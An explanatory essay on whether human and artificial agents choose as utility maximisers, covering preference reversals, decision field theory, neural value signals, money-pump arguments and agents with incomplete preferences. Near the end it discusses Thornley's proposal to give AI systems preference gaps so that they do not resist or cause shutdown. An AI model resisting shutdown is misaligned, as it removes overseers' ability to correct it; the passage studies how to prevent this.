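Someone looking for a flat could score each one on rent, size and location and add up the scores. Hayden and Niv (2021) list simpler methods in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. The flat-hunter could compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are about equal, or choose the flat that is best on the most features. When experimenters let people choose what information to see, people tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving on to the next feature. If they were working out each option's total value, they would finish assessing one option before starting another.

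Counting wins can produce a loop even when there is nothing odd about the person's tastes. Here is how three flats rank on each feature:

| Flat | Rent | Size | Location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and location, and C beats A on size and location. Anyone who prefers whichever option is better on more of these features will have the same kind of loop in their preferences as Maurice.

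Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people need such methods because they have no common scale for adding up different values. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates. The first scores 62 on an index of citations to her work and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the second scores 40 and 7. The university should hire the first if it wants a researcher and the second if it wants a teacher. If it wants both, Walasek and Brown say, no further value settles whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in citations outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching. When people reverse a preference, they may simply have switched from one value to another.

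As a thought experiment, they suggest telling people who are choosing a smartphone that battery life matters most. They expect that the usual effects of adding or removing other phones would then disappear. They may well be right, but this wouldn't show that there is no common scale, because a utility maximiser told to care mainly about battery life should also ignore the other phones.

### Preferences that build up over time

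Utility theory describes which option a person chooses but not how they deliberate beforehand. In 1993, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed decision field theory to describe both. Kaj Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, explains step by step how it develops from expected utility theory. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of each action. What they are thinking about at each moment slightly strengthens their preference for one action, and they act once that preference is strong enough. Psychologists call this kind of process evidence accumulation.

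In a simplified version, Ruth is choosing between a biscuit and an apple. At each moment she thinks either about taste, which moves her one step towards the biscuit, or about her health, which moves her one step towards the apple. She thinks about taste 60% of the time. She chooses an option once it is a certain number of steps ahead, and that number is higher when she is being careful.

| Lead she needs | Chance that she takes the biscuit | Average number of moments |
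| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 60% | 1 |
| 2 steps | 69% | 3.8 |
| 3 steps | 77% | 8.1 |

If she needs a lead of k steps to choose, the probability that she picks the biscuit is 1/(1 + (2/3)^k). This is the logit formula for two options whose utilities differ by about 0.41, with k in place of λ. An economist who saw only her choices could not tell whether she was following this process or maximising utility with random mistakes.

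The process differs in also predicting how long Ruth takes to decide. If she thought about taste 90% of the time and still needed a lead of 3 steps, she would decide in 3.7 moments on average instead of 8.1. Close decisions should therefore be slow. Hayden and Niv report that they often are, even when little is at stake. People can take so long to choose a brand of tuna that their time is worth more than any money they save. A maximiser who took the value of her time into account would be inclined to hurry when two brands are almost equally good, because choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

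The process can also make a person's usual choice depend on how long she deliberates. Suppose Ruth usually has an apple, so she starts one step ahead in its favour. If she is in a hurry and needs a lead of only 2 steps, she takes the biscuit 42% of the time. If she is careful and needs a lead of 3, she takes it 61% of the time. Her more likely choice switches from the apple to the biscuit, though her tastes haven't changed. A utility function over snacks can't predict this switch because it gives only one ranking.

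Busemeyer and Townsend added that people pay more attention to consequences as the moment of action approaches, and that attention to bad consequences grows faster than attention to good ones. Someone might happily agree in March to give a speech in June, then want to back out the night before, although they have learned nothing new about it.

The theory still uses utilities. Taste and health shift Ruth's preference by fixed amounts, and Sotala points out that the 1993 version doesn't let payoffs change over time, although he thinks they do. Walasek and Brown list evidence-accumulation models among those that assume a single scale of value. So slow decisions are evidence against an instant comparison of utilities, but not against utilities themselves.

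### Prices that contradict choices

Psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more serious problem in 1971. They gave people pairs of gambles with about the same average payoff. One gamble in each pair had a good chance of a small prize, and the other had a small chance of a large prize. People chose one gamble from each pair. Later they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

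Many people chose the safer gamble and then put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 73% of the 173 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of participants never made it. If people had fixed preferences and made random errors, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to go so heavily in one direction.

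Suppose someone chooses the safer gamble over the riskier one, but would want at least $4 to sell the safer gamble and at least $6 to sell the riskier one. If these prices are accurate, the safer gamble is as good to her as $4 and the riskier one is as good as $6. She prefers $6 to $4, but she also prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, so her preferences form a loop.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as a problem for economics. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that participants had too little reason to think carefully. Some participants got a flat fee of $7, while others played for real money. In one pair of gambles, the safer one had 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier one had 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The average payoffs were $3.86 for the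 safer gamble and $3.85 for the riskier one.

| What participants did | Flat fee | Real money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher | 56% | 70% |
| Chose the riskier gamble but priced the safer one higher | 10% | 13% |

(Each figure is a share of the occasions on which participants chose that gamble.)

The reversals persisted when real money was at stake. Grether and Plott wrote that the results suggested people were not optimising anything, even in very simple choices. But they didn't think economists should abandon preference theory without a better theory to replace it.

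Their conclusion was too strong. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman investigated the cause by also having people choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of cash. Only about 10% of the reversals involved a real loop in people's choices. Most happened because people overpriced the riskier gamble, asking more for it than a sum they would have chosen over it. The researchers proposed that naming a price in dollars makes people focus on the dollars they could win. An economist can therefore reasonably keep a utility function for choices and treat the prices as distorted, but this requires deciding whether the choices or the prices show what people want, since both are behaviour.

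### Prices that start from arbitrary numbers

In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether irrelevant numbers could influence how much people would pay for goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random procedure determined whether they actually bought it, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate the amount.

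The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines more than the other. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The students seemed to know which of two similar products they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

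This would weaken the case for treating consistent purchases as evidence of values that existed beforehand. A shopper could settle on an arbitrary price for one packet of biscuits, set her other prices by comparison with it, and easily pass GARP. But the effect has replicated less well than preference reversals have. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects in 2012 with ordinary goods and gambles. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of Ariely's experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original.

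Lichtenstein and Slovic took preference reversals to show that people construct their preferences when asked, instead of looking up a value they already had. The method people use depends on the question. But someone who loves chocolate will probably arrive at a preference for it by several methods, and will seem to have had a stable preference all along. The method matters most when the options are unfamiliar or nearly equal, as the gambles were.

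### Whether utility functions mislead

Sotala accepts that an "insanely complex" utility function could describe a person, but he thinks it would be a poor model to think with. He quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who complained in 1995 that utility theories don't explain where utilities come from, why they change or what happens while people deliberate. Sotala thinks utility functions are better suited to designing an AI system, because designers want it to have stable preferences and behave predictably.

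Commenters replied that economists predict much with simple utility functions, and that decision field theory would have to predict better to be worth the extra complexity. One gave the example of housing shortages under rent control. Sotala agreed that the model is sometimes useful and said he should have mentioned this. Another commenter thought such predictions were trivial. Becker's random shoppers partly support that view, since their demand also falls when prices rise. Someone else proposed a utility function that rewards whatever a person does, which drew the usual objection that it fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing.

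The most useful reply asked whether Sotala meant that utility functions fail to predict behaviour or that they fail to capture what people value. He said he mainly meant values, though he had doubts about behaviour too. A model can predict behaviour well and still get values wrong, as with the shoppers who all overrated biscuits. Sotala had considered the objection that dithering and shifts of attention are only limitations, and that people might have a utility function if they could think everything through. He allowed that this idea might be meaningful but doubted that it helps us understand people as they are now.

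Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a utility function built from preferences leaves out the values behind them, because it records only which options a person considers better than others. People choose for reasons, which they express with concepts such as "helpful", "honest" and "beautiful" that both describe a thing and judge it. If an AI system has only the information that someone prefers one film to another, it may not be able to work out what they would think of a new kind of film. It would do better if it also had the information that they liked the first for its artistry.

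An obvious answer is to build the utility function out of the reasons, as with the four final goals behind Ruth's biscuits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach but give two reasons why it isn't enough. First, people can't always trade their values off against each other, so their preferences may have gaps. Second, values are often not simple features of an option that a system can detect directly. For example, to judge whether an action is helpful, someone has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

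They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and finally acts on the resulting preferences. This model is compatible with the claim that people choose roughly as if they maximised utility, because the last stage may look just like utility maximisation. The criticism does, however, count against using a list of preferences as a full description of what someone cares about.

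### Whether the brain has a common scale

Many neuroscientists think that the brain does compute a single value for each option. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) argues that this happens in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published an experiment in 2006 in which they recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple, and the researchers can put both juices on one scale.

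Some neurons responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, some to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some to which juice it chose. Their responses did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or right, or which way the monkey had to move its eyes, so the neurons were not just preparing a movement. In other experiments, neurons in the region also reflected how long a monkey had to wait for juice and how hard it had to work. Male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons also reflected that trade-off.

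Values also have to change when tastes do. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) offered monkeys choices between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys drank, they tired of some rewards faster than others, and both their choices and the responses of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex shifted accordingly.

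Brain scans show a similar pattern in people. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 studies with 3,857 participants. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and part of the ventral striatum, studies mostly found more activity for outcomes that people valued more. This was true both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as rewards such as food. Other regions, such as the anterior insula, seemed to respond to both very good and very bad outcomes, which suggests that their activity reflects excitement rather than value.

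The rewards in those studies varied a great deal, so *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) covers only experiments in which people bid for goods under rules that reward honest bids. It combines 24 of these, with 731 participants, and again finds that activity in the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the amount people would pay. Both analyses show where studies tend to find activity, but they can't show that the same neurons represent money and food, because a scan averages over a very large number of neurons.

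### Whether the evidence needs a common scale

Hayden and Niv reply that anything that affects choice in these experiments will correlate with value, because researchers infer value from choice. A better drink attracts more attention and makes an animal move more vigorously, and a neuron could be responding to either. Neurons could also be responding to which drink is on offer, and with only three or four drinks, some will happen to respond most to the best and least to the worst. Many neurons in the region show no relation to value, and others respond less as value rises.

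Researchers also disagree about whether the value that neurons represent for an option stays the same when the alternatives change. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this suggests that the neurons represent which option the animal prefers. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the neurons were adjusting to the range of values on offer, so that a limited range of firing rates could cover both small and large differences. In support of this second view, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that neurons responding to one juice responded the same way whichever other juice was on offer.

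Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, two pictures that each signal 0.05 millilitres of juice should together produce about the same response as a single picture that signals 0.1 millilitres. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this.

They propose instead that animals learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In one well-known type of learning algorithm, a part called the critic estimates how good a situation is, and a part called the actor strengthens any action that turns out better than the critic's estimate. Suppose four buttons deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets the most juice it can, but its strengths don't show that two drops are better than one, or that the last two buttons are equally good.

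A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues seems to fit the view that processes other than utility maximisation produce human choice. People learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to take the one from the losing pair, although the other was clearly worth more. This makes sense if they had learned to take one option in each pair and avoid the other, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

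But direct learning of actions can't explain everything. The moderately trained rats that no longer wanted their pellets pressed the lever less before they could learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The critic also still has to compare different kinds of reward to determine whether an outcome was better than expected. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that such algorithms seem to need a common scale for rewards, though they say it need not be as consistent as an economist's utility function.

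Recordings can show that neural activity accompanies choices, but researchers have to interfere with the activity to find out whether it causes them. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta et al., 2020) describes an experiment that did this with electrodes in monkeys. According to WashU Medicine, where the researchers worked, the monkeys chose between varying amounts of drinks such as lemonade, peppermint tea and salted water by glancing at the one they wanted. Weak currents shifted their choices as expected if the currents had raised the values of the drinks, and stronger currents disrupted their choices. This is the best evidence so far that the activity helps cause choices.

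Results from damaging or switching off the orbitofrontal cortex are less clear. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that people with damage there more often make circular choices between foods, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A, as we'd expect if they had lost a common scale. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found that rats chose as before when researchers switched off the inner part of the region. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) found that rats needed the orbitofrontal cortex and a deeper region it connects to in order to choose, and describes earlier results as conflicting. Species differences may explain part of the disagreement, since Padoa-Schioppa and Cai say that neurons in rats don't combine quantity and delay into one value as those in monkeys do. Some work on rats also suggests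 that values in this region help the animals learn but do not directly drive their choices.

*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) still treats value coding as one of the main theories of what the orbitofrontal cortex does, and cites work suggesting that the region's value signals are enough to generate decisions. A rival theory, which Niv helped develop, is that the region tracks where an animal is in a task.

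Even a brain that computes values can choose inconsistently. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) compared monkeys' choices between two juices offered together and two offered one after the other. When the juices were offered in sequence, the monkeys chose less accurately and favoured the second one. The recordings suggested that weaker value signals reduced accuracy, while the bias arose later, when the monkeys compared the juices. Like Ruth at the shelf, the monkeys made choices that depended on the order of the options, but the monkeys' neurons were representing values throughout.

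## The argument that capable agents are pushed towards maximising utility

However people and monkeys choose, agents much more capable than either might choose differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Steve Omohundro, argue that such agents would come to maximise expected utility, whatever they were built from. Their case is the one Shah was answering. It is usually called the coherence argument, and it has three steps:

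1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led into a sure loss. It ends up worse off than it could have been, by its own standards, however chance events turn out.
2. Capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. So capable agents will choose as if they maximised expected utility.

Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) applies this to systems that can rewrite themselves. He thinks it is hard to show that a system with a complicated history will obey any particular list of axioms, and easier to show that breaking them leaves it worse off. He calls a weakness that uses up resources for no benefit a vulnerability. One of his examples is a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution would have corrected this behaviour if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it only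 corrects mistakes in situations that come up. A self-improving system could look for its weaknesses and remove them before they waste any resources.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts that perfectly consistent choices usually require too much computation, but part of his argument is that a machine's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to notice.

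### A pump in pennies

Suppose Maurice's preferences over pizza form a loop, as his preferences over holidays do. He prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. He starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and ten pennies, and a seller charges him a penny for each swap.

| Swap | Slice he now has | Pennies left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | Mushroom | 10 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 9 |
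| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 8 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 7 |

He has paid three pennies for the slice he started with. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. Yudkowsky's version charges only for the first swap, which still leaves the agent worse off. Maurice has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another option (keeping his slice) was better in one respect and worse in none. The pump gives him a reason to get rid of the loop in his preferences, but not to prefer any particular topping.

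Maurice could also escape by thinking ahead. If he knows all three offers are coming, he can work out that he would accept the last one, so taking the onion slice would leave him with mushroom. He prefers the pineapple slice he already has. So he turns down the onion slice, having paid one penny for a slice he likes better than the one he started with. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses more elaborate pumps that are meant to work even on agents who know every offer in advance.

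### Which axioms a pump supports

The pizza pump supports only part of transitivity, since it rules out only loops of strict preference. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between 10 and 11 grains of sugar in her tea, or between 11 and 12, but can tell 10 from 12 and prefers 10. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a loop. If she is exactly indifferent between neighbouring cups, a pumper can pay her a penny to move from 10 to 11 and another to move from 11 to 12. If she dislikes the extra sugar enough, the pumper can then charge her five pennies to go back to 10, leaving her three pennies poorer. But if she has a gap in her preferences between neighbouring cups instead of being indifferent, a penny may not be enough to move her, and the pump may fail.

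A money pump against someone who violates independence has to involve chance. For example, someone might prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence because the second pair of options is the first pair with a coin toss added, where heads pays nothing and tails gives the original option.

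Yudkowsky's money pump uses a switch with two settings, A and B, that starts at A. In a minute, someone will toss a coin. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays $1 million if the switch is at A and gives a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, the agent prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move it back to A. She is then two pennies poorer than if she had left the switch alone. If the coin lands heads, she wins nothing and has lost one penny.

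The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from two assumptions about choices made in stages: that an agent carries out her plans, and that at each stage she considers only what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can safely drop the second assumption. She pays the first penny, and when the coin lands tails she refuses to pay the second because she had planned not to. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. She gets the gamble she wanted, and the money pump fails. But she is now turning down a sure million that she would rather have, considering only what can still happen. A defender of resolute choice can reply that she cares about the whole plan, including the branches that didn't happen.

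The essay also claims, less convincingly, that an agent can avoid money pumps by predicting its own future choices and planning around them. Someone who foresees that she would move the switch back to A will leave it there and pay nothing. But if a bystander offers to glue the switch at B for $10, she may accept, because that is the only way she can trust herself to keep the gamble she prefers. She could have had the same gamble for free by moving the switch to B and leaving it there.

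Some violations of independence look quite reasonable. *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives several reasons for doubt, including an example from the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant about a couple who want to be fair to each other. Such a couple might, for instance, prefer tossing a coin between her favourite city and his to settling on either one, because the toss gives each of them a chance of getting their favourite. Independence forbids this preference if they consider the two cities equally good. They can avoid a money pump by sticking to the result of the toss.

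Gustafsson considers his money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but makes a weaker claim for continuity. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, he acknowledges that the versions of independence strong enough for the standard theorem need notably stronger assumptions than the weakest version. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the approach in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, arguing that people who favour or avoid bets with unknown odds will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free. Their argument does not assume that an agent expects to choose rationally after it has already made a mistake. *On The Independence Axiom*, by contrast, defends aversion to unknown odds as rational.

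Dropping the continuity axiom would change little about how agents behave. For example, a parent might care first about how many of her children survive and use everything else only to break ties. Representing these preferences takes two utility functions, with the second used only when options tie on the first. But two real actions hardly ever give a child exactly the same chance of survival, so she would nearly always act as if she maximised the first function alone.

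### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Completeness matters most to the dispute. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who has no preference between a picnic and bowling. The tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. If she had valued the two options exactly equally, she would now prefer bowling. If she still has no preference, she was never indifferent between them, and her preferences are incomplete.

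The test also works for terrible choices. Suppose you can save either your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. You then learn that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims. If the two rescues were exactly equal, the counselling would have to tip the choice towards saving your father, but most people would not let it decide whom they save. Bales and colleagues add that people can think about only finitely many things, so they could hardly have consistent preferences over infinitely many outcomes.

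The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. When AI developers ask people to compare two answers, forcing a choice can hide gaps in people's preferences and make a fully rational person look irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises developers for generally not allowing "these can't be compared" as a response.

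The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem establishes the first step of the coherence argument, because none rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's describe agents who satisfy the axioms, and neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, from sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. Yudkowsky suggests that the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, by which a strategy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities. Thornley points out that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky himself describes his examples as intuitive reasons to think that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

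There is a money pump for gaps, though. Suppose Ruth is torn between the picnic and bowling, and has a picnic planned at the old tram fare.

| Option | What it is | How Ruth compares it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Picnic at the old fare | Prefers it to A− |
| B | Bowling | No preference between it and A or A− |
| A− | Picnic with the fare ten cents higher | Worse than A |

A friend offers her bowling instead of the picnic. She has no preference between them, so she might accept. Another friend then offers her the picnic again at the higher fare, and she might accept that too. She ends up with the picnic she had planned, but it costs her ten cents more.

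Thornley replies that her preferences never force her to do this. She can follow the rule of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the picnic at the old fare, she refuses the one at the higher fare and goes bowling. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she has no preference between bowling and the more expensive picnic. Bales and colleagues had already suggested that such agents might escape money pumps by making plans or taking their past decisions into account.

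### What the rule costs

The rule would be a poor defence if it sometimes made Ruth choose something she liked less. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. She then has to take C, although she prefers B. Because her preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. She could therefore have foreseen that every remaining option would be worse than A, and kept A.

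If she can't foresee the offers, the rule may fail. She might give up the picnic for bowling and then find that the alley has closed. Her only options now are a picnic that costs ten cents more than the original and one that costs twenty cents more. Both are worse than the picnic she gave up, so she would have to break the rule, and should then take the cheaper one. But this loss is due to bad luck and ignorance, and someone with complete preferences could suffer it too.

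Ruth also needs to avoid missing gains. Suppose she has picnic A and can get a slightly better picnic, A+, only by first accepting bowling. If she always keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative, she never gets A+. She can solve this by looking ahead and accepting bowling in order to trade it for A+. If she doesn't know that A+ is coming, she will miss it, but she won't learn that she lost anything and so has no new reason to change her preferences.

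One commenter suggested that the rule gradually completes an agent's preferences, since each choice between options it can't compare adds a constraint. That seems only partly right. After choosing bowling, Ruth has to refuse the more expensive picnic, but she can still swap back to the cheaper one. She builds up a list of options she won't accept, but any two options not on it can remain incomparable. The rule also requires her to remember what she has turned down, which may be a burden over a long life.

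Shah thought that Thornley's doubt about completeness was essentially an objection Shah had already made, that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences. But he also thought Thornley was being unfair about theorems, since every theorem has conditions and a plain English summary always leaves some out. He offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent puts a price on moving from any situation to any other, and never loses money on a round trip. Then if it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out loops in the agent's preferences. Shah agreed that it assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. By the end they disagreed mostly about whether other writers had made a serious mistake.

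Gaps in preferences also make it harder to decide how to handle risk. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers a shopper who likes apples and oranges but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. She doesn't prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to keeping what she has, nor does she prefer gaining four oranges and losing two apples. Suppose someone offers her a coin toss between these two trades. On average she would gain one apple and one orange, which she would like. But she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has. Lederman proves that, if gaps are common enough, independence conflicts with the principle that you should prefer a lottery only if you prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to something you would otherwise get. He keeps the principle and gives up independence. An agent with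 gaps may therefore violate independence as well as completeness, while an expected utility maximiser satisfies both.

Thornley hopes to make AI systems easier to shut down by giving them gaps in their preferences. If a system were indifferent between being shut down now and later, a small advantage to either could lead it to resist or cause a shutdown. If it had a gap between the two instead, a small advantage would not give it a preference. The idea works only if the system keeps its gaps as it becomes more capable.

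### A committee with vetoes

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed modelling an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. For example, an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni, behaves like a committee of two, one of whom wants pepperoni and the other mushroom. The committee as a whole has no utility function, although each member does. Wentworth argued that any agent that has no loops in its preferences and chooses among finitely many options can be described as a committee of this kind, though it may need more than two members.

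His main real-world example was a financial market. Traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off, so nobody can pump money out of the market as a whole. But the market's response to an offer depends on which traders own what, so no utility function over its total holdings can describe its behaviour.

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, objected in a conversation that he later wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. He and Wentworth distinguish an agent that can't be pumped from one that also never passes up a sure gain. Suppose someone offers a market of two people these trades:

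- Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms.
- Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would end up with what he started with, and she could give him one of the peppers. Soares argues that if the two are clever and want peppers, they will find a way to make this deal. They then act like a single agent that cares about who gets what.

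Wentworth changed his mind about agents with gaps. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that a committee with vetoes does better by contracting into something close to a single maximiser. In its example, John and David have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
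| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Suppose they expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They agree that John will give up his veto, and that a coin toss will decide whether David gives up his. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni and leave the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. John and David each gain 20 units of utility on average.

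If David gives up his veto, the committee ranks all five toppings. If he keeps it, the only pair the committee leaves unranked is pepperoni and anchovy, and a utility function can assign the same value to both. In either case, the contract results in choices that fit a utility function.

The contract requires John and David to have roughly the same expectations about which offers will come, and the trades must be possible in practice. These conditions may not hold. A commenter imagined two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one. Neither would agree to be left behind, and no later trade could make up for it.

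Thornley objects that the members are oddly short-sighted. They refuse trades without looking ahead, yet they sign a contract for the sake of the future. If they knew they could later swap anchovy for pepperoni, they could take the anchovy for that reason and wouldn't need a contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the oddity, but say it fits a system whose preferences were set in advance by a designer, by evolution or by training. This is a serious reply in the case of AI, because training could remove gaps that reduce the system's reward even if the system never noticed the loss. Thornley accepts that training might make gaps hard to preserve. But then the pressure comes from training and the situations it includes, not from the agent noticing that it is losing out.

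### How strong the pressure is

People seldom meet anyone who runs a money pump. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) uses supermarket records and an index of how much a hypothetical trader could extract from inconsistent purchases. Real shoppers can also refuse odd offers. After one trip round the loop, Maurice is likely to notice that he has the same slice and fewer pennies, and stop. He can keep his three preferences and lose only three pennies. Wentworth would say that someone who remembers and stops doesn't really have a loop, because having a mushroom slice after paying for it twice is a different situation from having one at the start. That may be true, but it weakens the conclusion, because Maurice has avoided the loss without acquiring a utility function over toppings.

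Inconsistent choices can be wasteful even when nobody exploits them. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he chooses the transplant over the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more. To avoid such waste, he has to behave as if he put a consistent price on a life, though he needn't have one in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000 and is offered nothing in between, his choices fit any price in that range.

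Robert's case shows why the pressure on a capable agent could be strong. He makes many decisions with the same scarce resource, so his mistakes add up even if nobody tries to exploit him. But he started with one clear goal. The example shows that someone with such a goal should pursue it consistently, but we can learn much less from it about someone who can't decide how to compare saving a life with easing pain.

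*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may favour agents that act like maximisers, because those with circular preferences end up poorer. But it considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. Removing inconsistencies takes time and computing power, so an agent with limited time should fix one only if leaving it would be worse than the effort of fixing it. We should therefore expect capable agents to be most consistent about choices that are frequent, high-stakes and easy to compare, and to leave other inconsistencies alone. Omohundro's self-improving system can search for problems that haven't come up yet, but that search also uses resources.

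### Other stable forms of mind

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, suggests in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* that the expected utility maximiser may be only one of several forms a mind could grow into. She uses "VNM agent" (after von Neumann and Morgenstern) to mean one that maximises a fixed utility function for ever. She compares the theorems to physics problems that assume frictionless planes. They may show where a mind would end up under certain simplifications, while others would lead elsewhere. Some of the pull towards maximising might also come from imitation, since people who believe that rational agents maximise expected utility may try to get better at it.

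She tentatively offers an economy as an example of another form. It becomes better at producing what people want, but it has no fixed utility function because the people in it gain and lose money and influence. She adds, crediting Garrabrant with the idea, that an economy violates independence. Suppose a farmer fears a flood and a brewer doesn't. If a flood becomes possible, the farmer spends much of his money on defences. If the flood then doesn't come, he is poorer than he would have been, and the economy produces more of what the brewer wants. The economy's preferences about a world without a flood therefore depend on whether a flood was possible.

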